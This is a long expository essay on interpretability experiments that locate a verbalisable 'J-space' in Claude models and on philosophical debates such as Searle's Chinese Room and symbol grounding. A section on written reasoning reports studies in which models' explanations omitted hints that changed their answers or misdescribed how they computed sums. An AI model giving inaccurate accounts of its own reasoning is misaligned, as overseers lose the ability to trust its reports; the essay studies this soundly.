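In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it in one word. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens. The researchers then swapped the activation's coordinates along the directions for soccer and rugby. If an activation measures 5 along the soccer direction and 1 along the rugby direction, the swap makes these 1 and 5 and leaves everything at right angles to both directions unchanged. After the swap, the model said it had been thinking of rugby.

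The method partly guarantees this success, because it picks out directions by their effect on the model's words. A fairer comparison starts from a concept vector computed without the lens. To get one, the researchers recorded the model's activation just before it responded to "Tell me about" some concept, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then split this vector into a J-space part, made of 16 lens directions, and the rest. The J-space part held only about 6 to 7% of the variance.

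The researchers repeated the swap with each part, scaling both to the same size. Swapping the J-space part put the new concept among the model's five most probable answers in 59% of trials, compared with 88% for pure lens directions. Swapping the rest did so in 5%, and in none once they stopped later layers from writing the concept back into the J-space. So the model's ability to name a concept depends on a small part of its state for that concept. However, the experiment measures only naming, and the other 93% may have effects it does not detect.

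### Unspoken steps

The researchers also told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall." It wrote only the sentence. At the token "ook", in the middle of "crookedly", the lens listed "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". In the last layers it listed "edly", the rest of the word.

This result does not establish that the model was doing arithmetic internally, because nobody replaced "nine" with another number to see whether "seven" changed. It also gives little evidence of deliberate control, since mentioning a problem in the prompt made its answer appear in the lens almost as often as telling the model to concentrate on it.

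The example of the web-spinning animal is better evidence. "Spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens lists it in the middle layers. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a similar hidden step, swaps produced the matching new answer in 70% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

Swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the numbers, typically by about 17% of the way through the layers, which suggests that the model uses the animal to find the number. If the direction for "spider" simply contained some of the direction for "8", so that swapping the animals also inserted a new answer, both swaps should work at the same depth.

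Gurnee and colleagues then built states for the hidden steps without using the lens, as they had for the concepts. Swapping the J-space part of these states changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions, and swapping the rest changed it in 28%. The second figure fell to 6% when they held the concept's J-space part fixed. Most of the effect therefore passes through the J-space, even when the change begins outside it.

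A single state can also serve several purposes. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), replacing "France" with "China" in the model's internal state led it to give Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent. The paper argues that the swap would have changed at most one answer if the model kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question. Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, however, swaps worked only 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. At normal strength, they worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with numbers.

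That failure weakens the evidence from "nine" and "seven". The model may work with small numbers outside the J-space, or its states for them may not line up with the lens's directions for number words. A longer sum, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, provides better evidence. Claude Opus 4.5 answered it without writing any steps, and the lens's top number was 21, then 42, then 49 in progressively later layers. Activation patching confirmed that each number mattered at the depth where the lens showed it.

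### The paired-question test

In all these cases, the lens finds a word for something the model is using. The paired-question test is meant to detect information that the model uses without having a word for it ready. The researchers showed the model the same short passage twice, once after a question asking for the next word and once after a question asking it to name some property of the passage. Since the passage was identical, only the question could explain a difference in what the lens found there.

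One passage called for a verb in the past tense. When the model only had to continue the passage, it used the past tense, but "past" never appeared in the lens. When it was asked when the events took place, "past" appeared while it was reading the passage. Another passage called for an adjective. When the model was asked for the next word, it gave "unacceptable", and neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the lens. When it was asked what part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared in the lens at three places. In four further passages, which tested British spelling, formality, grammatical number and tone, the label also rarely or never appeared unless the question called for it.

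A related experiment used a probe for tense, with the part that lay in the J-space removed. A past-tense sentence moved the probe by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed low in the lens's ranking. Telling the model to *imagine* that a present-tense sentence was in the past raised "past" in the ranking but barely moved the probe. The state that registers a text's tense can therefore vary separately from the one that makes the word "past" available.

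The paired-question test has two weaknesses. It counted only the label for each property, so the lists could have contained other words about earlier times even when they lacked "past". The researchers also did not erase the tense information to see whether the continuation went wrong. Because the model gets the verb right, we can infer that it uses some information about tense, but not that it uses the state the probe found.

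Two other experiments do include interventions. One used eight passages in different languages, and the other used 11 passages broken into lines of regular length. To continue these lines, a model has to track how many characters each one contains. The table gives one example of each.

| Task | Is the label in the lens? | Effect of swapping the label |
|---|---|---|
| Continue a Spanish passage | Yes | None: the model still writes Spanish |
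| Name the passage's language | Yes | "Spanish" becomes "French" |
| Name an author who wrote in it | Yes | García Márquez becomes Victor Hugo |
| Continue lines of regular length | No | None: the line breaks in the same place |
| Say how long a line is | Yes | "46" becomes "65" |
| Give the first letter of that number | Yes, most often | "F" becomes "S" |

All three Spanish tasks require the model to identify the language, and "Spanish" appears in the lens each time, but the label affects only two of the tasks. A word's appearance in the lens therefore doesn't prove that the model is using it for the task.

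These results support a distinction between content *in use*, content *ready for words* and *words produced*. The length of a line is in use when the model breaks the line in the right place. It is ready for words when the model can report it or reason from it. When the model gives only the first letter of a number, it has the number ready for words but does not write it. Similarly, a fluent speaker puts verbs in the past tense without thinking "past tense", but can usually name the tense if asked.

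It is less clear whether content that a model uses but does not state is content in the full sense. A model that breaks lines at a certain length can also supply that length when the task changes, so it can put this information to new uses. This suggests that its line breaks are not just a built-in habit like that of Dennett's chess program, which tended to get its queen out early although nothing in its code represented that aim. A defender of Fodor could reply that the model represents the length only once the length is in the J-space, and that until then it merely has the means to work it out. To answer this, researchers would have to find the state that controls the line breaks and show that changing that state alters the breaks as a different line length would.

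### A lens that can only find words

The lens has directions only for single tokens, so everything it finds will look like a word or part of one. "Photosynthesis" takes more than one token, so the best the lens can list is "phot". Gurnee and colleagues built an extension that uses a list of about 12,700 words and can also handle names. When asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answered "Russian". When they swapped the extension's direction for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven, the model answered "German". Swapping the directions for the first fragments of the two names did not have this effect.

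Even a complete vocabulary wouldn't show how the concepts are related. A list containing "trusts", "Marta" and "ferry" would be the same whether Marta trusts the ferry owner or he trusts her. The researchers acknowledge that their method treats the J-space as a loose collection of concepts and that the model may organise them in ways the lens can't detect.

The lens also does not show that a model reasons in words. If a model reasoned with something like a map of the river, the lens might list "bridge" and "north", or nothing recognisable. The researchers suggest that word-like states may have a special role because models mostly take in and produce text, and they predict that models able to generate images could develop a visual counterpart. They also acknowledge that their account may be incomplete.

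The effects on reasoning are more informative than those on naming, because the method did not guarantee that the J-space would matter for anything besides naming. In another test, the researchers deleted the ten strongest lens directions at every token, except those for words the model was already likely to say. With the heaviest deletion, the model did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions and on finding answers in a passage, but its score on questions with a hidden step fell almost to zero. Translation and summarising also got much worse. This pattern doesn't quite match the human division between careful thought and habit, since a fluent bilingual often translates without much thought.

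### Outside assessments

Anthropic has a commercial interest in results that make Claude look sophisticated, and outsiders can't examine its models' activations. But it released code for the method and asked outside researchers to comment. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects their responses, including one by Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind and independently replicated some of the findings on an openly available model.

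*J-Space* describes a much smaller check. Its author gave Google's Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". "Spiders" topped the Jacobian lens's list at layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens gave "spider" only after layer 26. This shows that the lens can find an unspoken step in another company's model. However, this is only one prompt, and the author did not try a swap on it.

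The comparison with human thought comes from *global workspace theory*. On this theory, many specialised processes run in the brain without awareness, and information becomes available for speech and reasoning when it enters a shared workspace that all of these processes can access. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, assess the parallel in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* They call the finding a landmark because it provides a version of the theory whose mechanism researchers can test. They are most interested in the fact that the J-space emerged in training without anyone designing it into the model.

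They also see differences. The brain keeps a thought active through loops of signals, whereas information in a language model passes through the layers only once for each token. The J-space seemed to hold about 25 concepts at a time, compared with three or four items in human working memory. Dehaene and Naccache suspected that many of the 25 were facets of one idea, and a later test supported this. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six appeared in the lens at any point, and one or two at any single layer.

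Their verdict is informed but not wholly independent. They discussed the work with the Anthropic team while it was in progress, their suggestions led to new experiments, and the results favour their own theory. According to that theory, being conscious of something is the same as its entering the workspace. But Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences, and their evidence for content that is ready to be put into words does not depend on whether it does.

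### Whether written reasoning is an accurate report

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may not show how they reached their conclusions. Dehaene and Naccache point to earlier Anthropic research in which Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it had added two numbers had little to do with how it got the result. The model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, but internally one group of features estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit.

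Yanda Chen and colleagues tested written reasoning more broadly in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. In the other cases, the hint influenced the answer but the written reasoning didn't mention it. Both models date from early 2025, so the rates for current ones may differ.

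A model's written account of its reasoning can be incomplete and still be part of that reasoning. When Gurnee and colleagues deleted the strongest J-space directions, the model did much better on school maths problems when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly. They think it used the written steps to hold results it would otherwise have to keep in the J-space. If Marta does a long division on paper, the figures help her reach the answer, but they don't record why she decided to divide.

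Other researchers have trained models to reason through several steps without writing them out. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Shibo Hao and colleagues took a small model, GPT-2, and fed its last vector back in as the next input instead of first turning it into a token. On a set of logic problems that required planning, this model got 97% right, against 78% for a version that wrote out its steps. On school maths problems it did worse than that version, with 34% against 43%.

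One of the maths problems required multiplying 3 by 3 by 60. When Hao and colleagues converted the model's first unwritten step into words, the likely tokens included "180" (3 × 60) and "9" (3 × 3), either of which could be the first result. If the model had written the step out, it would have had to give just one of them. The researchers take this as a sign that a vector can represent several options at once.

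However, the model learned to do this with the help of words. Hao and colleagues first trained it on written solutions, then replaced the written steps with vectors a few at a time. When they skipped the written stage, the model scored no better on the maths problems than one that answered straight away. The men with aphasia who found rules in lists of numbers had spoken English for decades beforehand, so they too may have needed language to learn a kind of reasoning that they could later do without it.

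## The Chinese Room argument

Someone could accept that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a state for spiders and uses it to work out how many legs the web-spinning animal has, and still deny that the model understands the question. The best-known argument for this position comes from *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), in which Searle argued that running a program is never enough by itself to make a computer understand anything.

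### Searle in the room

Searle's example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. People who hear this will say that he didn't eat the hamburger, although that isn't stated in the story. Schank's program could give such answers because his group had given it a "script", a representation of what usually happens in restaurants.

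Searle was attacking what he called *strong AI*, which claims that a computer running a program like Schank's literally understands stories, and that the program explains how people understand them. He had no objection to *weak AI*, his name for using programs as tools to test ideas about the mind.

To test these claims, Searle imagined doing the program's work himself. He is alone in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him how to match symbols in one batch with symbols in another, and which symbols to hand back when he receives the third batch. The rules are *formal*, so he can follow them just by recognising the shapes of the symbols. He doesn't know that the people outside call the first batch "a script", the second "a story", the third "questions", and the symbols he hands back "answers".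 Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's.

The people outside also give him stories and questions in English. Readers would find his answers equally good in both languages. But he understands the English stories and has no idea that the Chinese ones are about restaurants, or even that they are stories. When he answers in Chinese, he is doing what a computer does when it runs the program, so he concluded that the computer "has nothing more than I have in the case where I understand nothing."

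Searle was more cautious about the second claim than the first. He thought the example showed that a program is not enough to explain understanding. He allowed that a program might still be part of the explanation, but saw no reason to believe that it was.

Searle accepted that machines can think. He held that people are machines of a kind, and that an artificial device with the same causal powers as a brain would think too. He considered it an empirical question whether other materials could have those powers, like whether photosynthesis could work with something other than chlorophyll. He also agreed that understanding comes in degrees, and said that he understood French less well than English and German less well than French, but he insisted that the computer understood nothing at all.

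### The premise that carries the weight

Searle later restated the argument as a short list of premises, in 1984 and again in the *Scientific American* article *Is the brain's mind a computer program?* (1990). In this version, *syntax* means the shapes of symbols and the rules for rearranging them, and *semantics* means what the symbols are about.

1. Programs are formal (syntactic).
2. Human minds have mental contents (semantics).
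3. Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of semantics nor sufficient for it.
4. So programs by themselves are neither constitutive of minds nor sufficient for them.

If syntax were "constitutive of" semantics, meaning would consist in syntax, and if it were "sufficient" for semantics, it would guarantee meaning. The first premise follows from how computer scientists define programs, and few people deny the second. In 1980 Searle supported the contrast between them by pointing out that the belief that it is raining has no particular formal shape, because people can express it in many ways in different languages. This is the wording claim again, and it does not show that symbols and rules are insufficient for content. Jerry Fodor accepted the wording claim and still held that people reason by manipulating mental symbols according to their form.

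The argument therefore depends mainly on the third premise. Searle (1990) wrote in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* that the conclusion "follows immediately" from the other two, but it doesn't follow without some principle that connects them.

The story of the room would prove the third premise if nothing in the room understood Chinese while it ran the program, since one such case is enough to show that running the program does not guarantee understanding. But the man can speak only for himself. To conclude that nothing else in the room understands Chinese, Searle needs to assume that if anything there did, it would be the man. Unless he can defend that assumption, the story illustrates the premise without proving it. Searle later said that the story was only meant to remind people of an obvious truth, which suggests that he didn't think the premise needed much proof.

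David Chalmers objected to Searle's argument with a parody, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*. The parody argues that recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so carrying out a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. The mistake is to treat a written recipe like one that somebody carries out with flour and an oven. Similarly, a program that isn't running cannot even add, but a computer that runs it is a physical system whose states cause one another.

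Searle answered that someone could run the same program on water pipes, or on a roll of toilet paper and some pebbles, so the electrical properties of a particular computer are irrelevant to strong AI. In his view, the different devices have only the program in common. His opponents reply that they also share a causal organisation, since in each device a given state would lead to a given next state. The parody shows that "syntax by itself" is ambiguous. Philosophers still dispute whether the right causal organisation is enough for meaning, whatever the material.

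### The man and the system

Many critics agree that the man doesn't understand Chinese but say that he is only one part of a larger system, as a processor is one part of a computer. According to the *systems reply*, the understanding belongs to the whole system, which includes the rules, the stores of symbols and his notes.

Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head, and leave the room to talk to people outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not know the Chinese word for "hamburger". Since the system would be only a part of him, Searle argued, it couldn't understand anything that he didn't.

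This assumes that a person has every ability that any part of him has. The philosopher Jack Copeland denied this assumption. Some part of a cricketer's brain may solve the equations needed to catch a ball, although the cricketer himself can't solve them. The computer scientist John McCarthy made a similar objection in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980). He called the man Mr Hyde and the process in the man's head Dr Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but McCarthy held that Jekyll does, provided the process meets certain other conditions for understanding.

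Searle thought that dividing the man in this way begged the question. The part of him that speaks English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese part knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". The only reason to credit the Chinese part with understanding is that it gives the right outputs for its inputs, and the dispute is about whether that is enough. By such a loose standard, he said, a stomach would understand things too, since one can describe digestion as information processing.

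Searle's complaint is fair against anyone who offers the systems reply as proof that the room understands. But it doesn't save his argument, because his critics need only show that the man's ignorance doesn't settle whether the room understands. Searle also bases his description of the Chinese part on what the man knows about the symbols, which is poor evidence of what the Chinese part knows.

The *virtual mind reply* is a variant that Marvin Minsky and others proposed as soon as the argument appeared. On this view, a running program might create a mind that understands Chinese and is distinct from both the man and the whole system, much as one games console can run two characters, one who speaks only Chinese and another who speaks only English. David Cole, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, supports the idea by imagining a note passed into the room that asks in Chinese,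 "What did you have for breakfast?" The answer will not describe Searle's breakfast. The program might also answer in Korean, with different memories and opinions, and deny knowing any Chinese. Cole argues that neither speaker can be identical with the system that produces both, because one thing cannot both know Chinese and not know it.

Cole concludes only that if running the program creates an understanding of Chinese, the one who understands is not Searle. Different memories and opinions don't show that a second person exists, since a novelist can write two characters who disagree without creating two people. The physicist Roger Penrose found it implausible that a disembodied understanding could arise from someone's calculations without affecting that person's consciousness. His objection is a reason for doubt, but it is not the simple refutation Searle thought he had.

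### A camera in the room

The man might fail to understand the Chinese word for "hamburger" because he has never connected it with a hamburger. According to the *robot reply*, a computer could make that connection if its designers put it in a robot with a camera, arms and legs.

Searle first observed that this reply abandons the idea that thinking is only manipulating symbols, because it adds causal relations with the world. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the legs. But he doesn't know this, and he follows his rules as before.

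To put the man in the computer's position, Searle has to give him what the computer gets, which is numbers and not the camera's picture. If a screen showed him a hamburger next to the Chinese word for it, he would soon learn the word, but by using his own eyes and knowledge of hamburgers. A colour photograph a thousand pixels wide and a thousand high would reach him as three million numbers, one each for the red, green and blue in every pixel, and nothing about them would look to him like a hamburger.

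Even a picture that the person in the room could see would not determine what the symbols mean because, like Wittgenstein's picture of a man on a hill, it would fit more than one content. The robot reply is therefore weak as a claim that pictures supply the meaning symbols lack, but stronger as a claim about causes. In the robot, real hamburgers cause certain numbers, which cause other states, which move the arm towards the food.

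Fodor defended this stronger version in 1980. He agreed with Searle that running the same program as a brain is not enough for having beliefs, but thought that the right causal connections to the world might be. He considered a man passing messages inside the robot's head a clear example of the wrong connection, and argued that Searle had inferred from the failure of this one connection that all others fail too. Fodor also admitted that nobody knew which connections were right, so his reply depended on a theory of content that did not yet exist.

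Tim Crane suggested that if the man acted among Chinese people as well as memorising the rules, he would eventually work out what the symbols meant. That may be true of a man, who already knows what people, food and conversations are. It is a separate problem whether a system that starts without such knowledge could get meaning from symbols. The psychologist Stevan Harnad compared this problem to learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone.

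### Water pipes and the luminous room

Another response, the *brain-simulator reply*, replaces the story program with one that simulates every neuron firing in a native Chinese speaker's brain while she understands a story. Its proponents argue that if the brain understands the story, surely the simulation does too.

Searle imagined the man operating a huge set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse (a junction between neurons) in the Chinese speaker's brain. The rules tell him which taps to turn, and the right answers come out at the other end. Searle said that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the pipes reproduce the pattern of firings without the brain's power to produce mental states. He compared this to a computer simulation of a rainstorm, which doesn't make anyone wet.

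But a simulation sometimes does produce the real thing. A calculator program on a laptop imitates a pocket calculator, and its sums are just as correct. Searle needs a reason to think that understanding is more like rain than like arithmetic. His original story also relied on a man who could tell us that he understood nothing. We can't get such a report from the pipes, so the verdict on them rests on a feeling that plumbing could not understand a story.

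Zenon Pylyshyn challenged that feeling in 1980. Suppose surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. She goes on talking as before, but if Searle is right, she will at some point stop meaning anything by her words. It is hard to say when this would happen, or how she could report it. The case makes it harder to say what the brain's special causal powers do, but it does not refute Searle, since many real differences come about gradually.

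Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a machine think?*, tried to show why the feeling is unreliable. They constructed an argument in the form of Searle's:

1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance.
3. Forces by themselves are neither constitutive of luminance nor sufficient for it.
4. So electricity and magnetism are neither constitutive of light nor sufficient for it.

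In the 1860s, James Clerk Maxwell proposed that light consists of electromagnetic waves. A critic could have waved a magnet in a dark room, seen no light, and declared the third premise obvious. Maxwell's theory implies that the waving does produce electromagnetic waves, but the critic waves too slowly to see them, since they are visible only if the magnet moves back and forth at least 400 trillion times a second.

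The analogy shows that Searle's confidence in his third premise might come from ignorance. It does not show that the premise is false, because nobody has a theory of meaning as good as Maxwell's theory of light. Searle thought the comparison failed because electromagnetic waves have physical effects, whereas formal symbols have none of their own. This brings back the dispute over whether "the program" refers to stored code or to a running machine.

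The Churchlands agreed with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese. They thought it used the wrong method, because they took the brain to be a network that transforms vectors, not a system that follows rules for symbols. Searle replied that people in a gymnasium could carry out a network's calculations by hand, and none of them would understand Chinese either. Copeland's objection applies here too, because a whole can have an ability that none of its parts has.

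### Other minds and Block's machine

According to the *other-minds reply*, behaviour is our only evidence that other people understand Chinese, so we should accept the same evidence from a computer. Searle answered that he was asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. He argued that a program and its outputs can exist without that understanding.

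This answer relies on the room having already established that point, and it leaves a practical difficulty. If an alien with an unfamiliar body learned English and talked sensibly with us for years, most of us would say that it understood. Searle would allow us to say the same of a convincing robot as long as we knew nothing more about it, but he thought we should change our minds if we learned that a formal program produced its behaviour. When we judge dogs, he said, we rely on both their behaviour and their being made of the same kind of stuff as we are.

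Knowing how a system works can outweigh the evidence from its behaviour. Ned Block gave a clear example in a 1981 paper, "Psychologism and Behaviorism". He imagined a machine whose programmers have listed every sensible conversation that could fit into a test of a fixed length. When the judge types something, the machine finds a listed conversation that starts with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It could pass the test, but only by looking things up. Block thought the machine had no more intelligence than a toaster, and that all the intelligence on display was the programmers'.

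Nobody could build Block's lookup machine. Even if there were only ten sensible choices for each token, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ conversations of 100 tokens, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But Block's argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle. If a system that works out its answers and one that looks them up can behave identically, then whether a system is intelligent depends on how it produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

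Block's conclusion is much weaker than Searle's. Searle wrote that his point was that no formal method would be sufficient, not that machines can give the same outputs by different methods. Block objects to one method, which involves no reasoning about the question, and leaves open that a better program might understand. He was also among the first to press the systems reply.

### Whether syntax is in the machine

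The original argument treats it as a fact that the man and the computer run the same program. In his 1990 address and later work, Searle questioned whether there are such facts. A physicist can measure the voltages in a computer, but nothing in physics makes one voltage a 1 and another a 0. Searle concluded that syntax is *observer-relative*, meaning that a process counts as computation only because somebody interprets it that way. He claimed that some pattern in the movement of a wall's molecules would match the structure of the word processor WordStar, so on the usual definitions the wall would be running WordStar. According to a review of one of his books in The New York Review of Books, if a program exists only for a mind that interprets it, then trying to explain the mind as a program is incoherent.

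Critics reply that a wall does not do what a word processor does. If someone typing in WordStar had pressed K instead of J, a K would have appeared on the screen. No pattern that an observer finds in the wall has this property, because the observer picks it to fit one sequence of events, without regard to what would have happened otherwise. A computer's states depend on one another in ways that anyone can test, whatever we call them.

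Searle presented his later claim, that computers don't in themselves have syntax, as going further than his first argument. The two are compatible if we read the first as saying that even if computers did have syntax, it would not give them semantics. But the later claim weakens his favourite slogan, that a computer has syntax and no semantics. If a computer is in itself only a system of causes, nobody has to explain how it gets from syntax to meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point with a toaster, which one could describe as turning light squares into dark ones, or 0s into 1s, though there is no philosophical problem about how syntax produces toast. The question about computers would then be whether the right causes can give a state content, and Searle did not design the room to answer that.

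### The room with a language model in it

Schank's group wrote its restaurant script by hand, but nobody writes such rules for a language model. If the man in the room had to run Llama 2 7B, the instructions might fill only a few pages and would mostly be for multiplying and adding. The rest of the book would consist of the model's seven billion weights. Each new token would take him roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight, or about 440 years at one operation a second without sleep.

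The premise that syntax is not sufficient for semantics, if true, applies to this book as much as to Schank's, because each step depends only on the sizes of the numbers, not on what they might stand for. The fact that training produced the weights makes no difference, because the man could also do the training by hand, adjusting the numbers after each wrong prediction, without learning any Chinese. Adding images wouldn't change this, since he would receive them as more numbers.

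The supporting story has become less persuasive. The philosopher Andy Clark agreed with Searle about Schank's program, and the Churchlands agreed with him about the room, but all three thought neural networks were different. Language models are neural networks, so someone who holds this view can accept the original story and still think a language model might understand.

Searle held that a computer's apparent meaning is solely in the minds of its programmers and users. This account also fits language models less well. Schank's group knew which symbols stood for restaurants, but the developers of a language model don't know in advance which activations have to do with spiders and have to search for them. A defender of Searle could say that the meaning comes from the people who wrote the training text, as bibliotechnism holds, or from the researchers who interpret the activations they find.

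The second suggestion does not explain the experiments. When Anthropic's researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in Claude's activations, its answer changed to match, and it would have done so even if nobody had named the activations. The organisation they found therefore does not depend only on an observer's interpretation. But Searle could accept all this and call it a more complicated syntax, since showing that a state has the right effects does not show that it is about spiders. The man's failure to recognise the state is no evidence that it isn't about spiders, because he couldn't tell what a neuron was doing from a list of its firings either.

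It is also less clear what the "system" is. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents as a language model plus a *harness*, ordinary code that writes prompts, calls tools and keeps track of the task. A defender of the systems reply might attribute the understanding to the running model or to the model and harness together. A defender of the virtual mind reply might instead attribute it to the character the model is playing, and the same model can play different characters in different conversations.

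Asking a language model whether it understands does not help settle the question. Cole reports that in 2024 ChatGPT said it understood English words, then agreed that Searle's argument applied to it and that it lacked genuine comprehension. Neither answer is good evidence, because ChatGPT's training text probably included decades of writing about the Chinese Room, and developers also train models in how to talk about themselves.

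### Whether explaining a mechanism explains a mind away

Searle said that we should stop crediting a robot with mental states once we know that it runs a program. This is an early example of a *debunking argument*, which is meant to remove our reason for thinking that a system has a mind, not to prove that it lacks one. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) assesses two kinds of debunking argument that people use against language models.

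One kind appeals to models' failures. If a student does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, the tutor should suspect that she has memorised the answers. Similarly, a model that solves a problem but fails on a slightly reworded version may lack the ability it seemed to have. Grzankowski and colleagues accept this reasoning but warn that failures can have other causes. Models have miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry", which may be because they receive the word in chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry" rather than as separate letters. People also make predictable mistakes. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, though they know that the Ark was Noah's.

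The other kind appeals to causes. A critic explains the model's behaviour by its training and calculations, and concludes that there is no need to mention beliefs or understanding. Grzankowski and colleagues find that neither strategy is decisive, and that both often assume what their opponents deny. For example, matrix multiplication and a belief that the bridge is closed are competing explanations of what a model does only if they cannot both be true of the same event. Neuroscientists may one day explain Marta's turn off the main road in terms of neurons, but few people would conclude that she had no belief about the bridge.

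Searle held that brains produce minds by physical processes, so he could not have thought that every mechanical explanation rules out a mental one. He would have said that a *formal* mechanism is different because it can operate without any understanding. But that claim is his third premise, so the debunking argument is only as strong as that premise.

Learning how a system works sometimes shows that it never did what it seemed to do. This is true of Block's machine and of Clever Hans, a horse who seemed to tap out the answers to sums but was responding to unconscious cues from his trainer. It would also be true of a language model that merely repeated a stored answer. Researchers have traced arithmetic that Claude Opus 4.5 did without writing it out, and this does not seem to be a case of repeating a stored answer, though it does not show that the model understands what numbers are.

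Grzankowski and colleagues go on to defend a positive view. They think that a system that converses coherently and knowledgeably deserves to be treated as having a mind, in some respects, until there is a good reason to think otherwise. This starting point is more doubtful for language models than for aliens or animals, because developers train the models on human writing. We would expect them to sound like people with minds whether or not they had any. (Two of the paper's four authors work at Google, which makes such models.)

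They limit their claim to states that make few metaphysical demands, such as knowledge, beliefs and desires, and advise more caution about consciousness. Some researchers think a body may matter even to whether something has a mind. The paper cites some of them, including the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who argued in 2025 that consciousness probably depends on being alive, a view close to Searle's. Searle would have rejected the division between demanding and undemanding states, because he came to hold that a state has content of its own only if it is at least potentially conscious.

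## Whether meaning can be learned from text alone

Unlike the man in the Chinese Room, who already speaks a language and knows what hamburgers are, a language model trained only on text starts with no language and never sees a hamburger. Several philosophers and computer scientists have argued that such a system cannot learn what any word means, however much text it is trained on.

Putnam gave an early version of the argument in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). He imagined a machine built for the imitation game, Alan Turing's 1950 test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The machine chats convincingly about apples and steeples but has no eyes, ears or hands. Putnam said people have language entry rules, which take them from seeing an apple to saying "I see an apple", and exit rules, which take them from saying "I'll buy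 some apples" to buying some. The machine has neither, and two such machines could go on fooling each other even if the rest of the world disappeared. Putnam therefore saw no more reason to think the machine's word "apple" refers to apples than to think an ant has drawn Churchill when its trail in the sand happens to look like him.

The machine has one link to apples, through the programmers who have seen them. Putnam thought this was too weak, because the machine would talk in the same way if apples ceased to exist. If the bridge fell down overnight, Marta would also talk about it as usual at breakfast, but she would stop when she reached the river or read the news. A model that can look up the highway authority's page might stop too. Putnam's argument therefore works best against a model that gets no new information after training. Even that model depends on apples more than his machine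 did, since it learned from millions of sentences by people who had seen apples, and would have learned something different if apples had never existed.

### A dictionary and no first language

Harnad named the *symbol grounding problem* in a 1990 paper of that title. Suppose someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each string of characters she looks up leads only to more strings, in what Harnad called a merry-go-round. She might still succeed by drawing on her own language and her knowledge of what people write about, as people have done to decipher ancient scripts. In Harnad's harder case, someone has to learn Chinese from the dictionary as a *first* language.

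Harnad's solution was to ground a few basic symbols in the senses and build the others from them. In his account, a person first forms *iconic* representations, which are copies of what reaches her senses, such as the shapes that horses cast on the retina. From these she learns *categorical* representations, which keep only the features that distinguish horses from other things. He suggested that a neural network could learn to pick out these features. The word "horse" then names whatever has them. Once she has grounded "horse" and "stripes", someone can tell her that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and she will recognise the first one she sees.

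The set of basic words could be small. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2016), Philippe Vincent-Lamarre, Harnad and colleagues treated dictionaries as networks of definitions and found that about 1% of the words were enough to define all the rest, directly or through other defined words.

Harnad agreed with Searle that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding. He asked what else a system needs for its symbols to have meaning in themselves, rather than only for the people who interpret them. He was more hopeful than Searle about robots because he held that sensing is not symbol manipulation, so the man in the room could not do a camera's job by following rules. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, separates Harnad's question from the prior question of how a physical system comes to represent anything. Harnad begins with a system that already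 has symbols and asks how they connect to something other than symbols.

### The octopus test

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on linguistic form has no way to learn meaning. They defined *form* as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or sounds, and *meaning* as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents speakers can use them to convey. A speaker might say "The bridge is closed" to make a driver turn round, or to excuse being late. Understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it. Intents are mostly about things outside language, but a language model's training text contains only the expressions.

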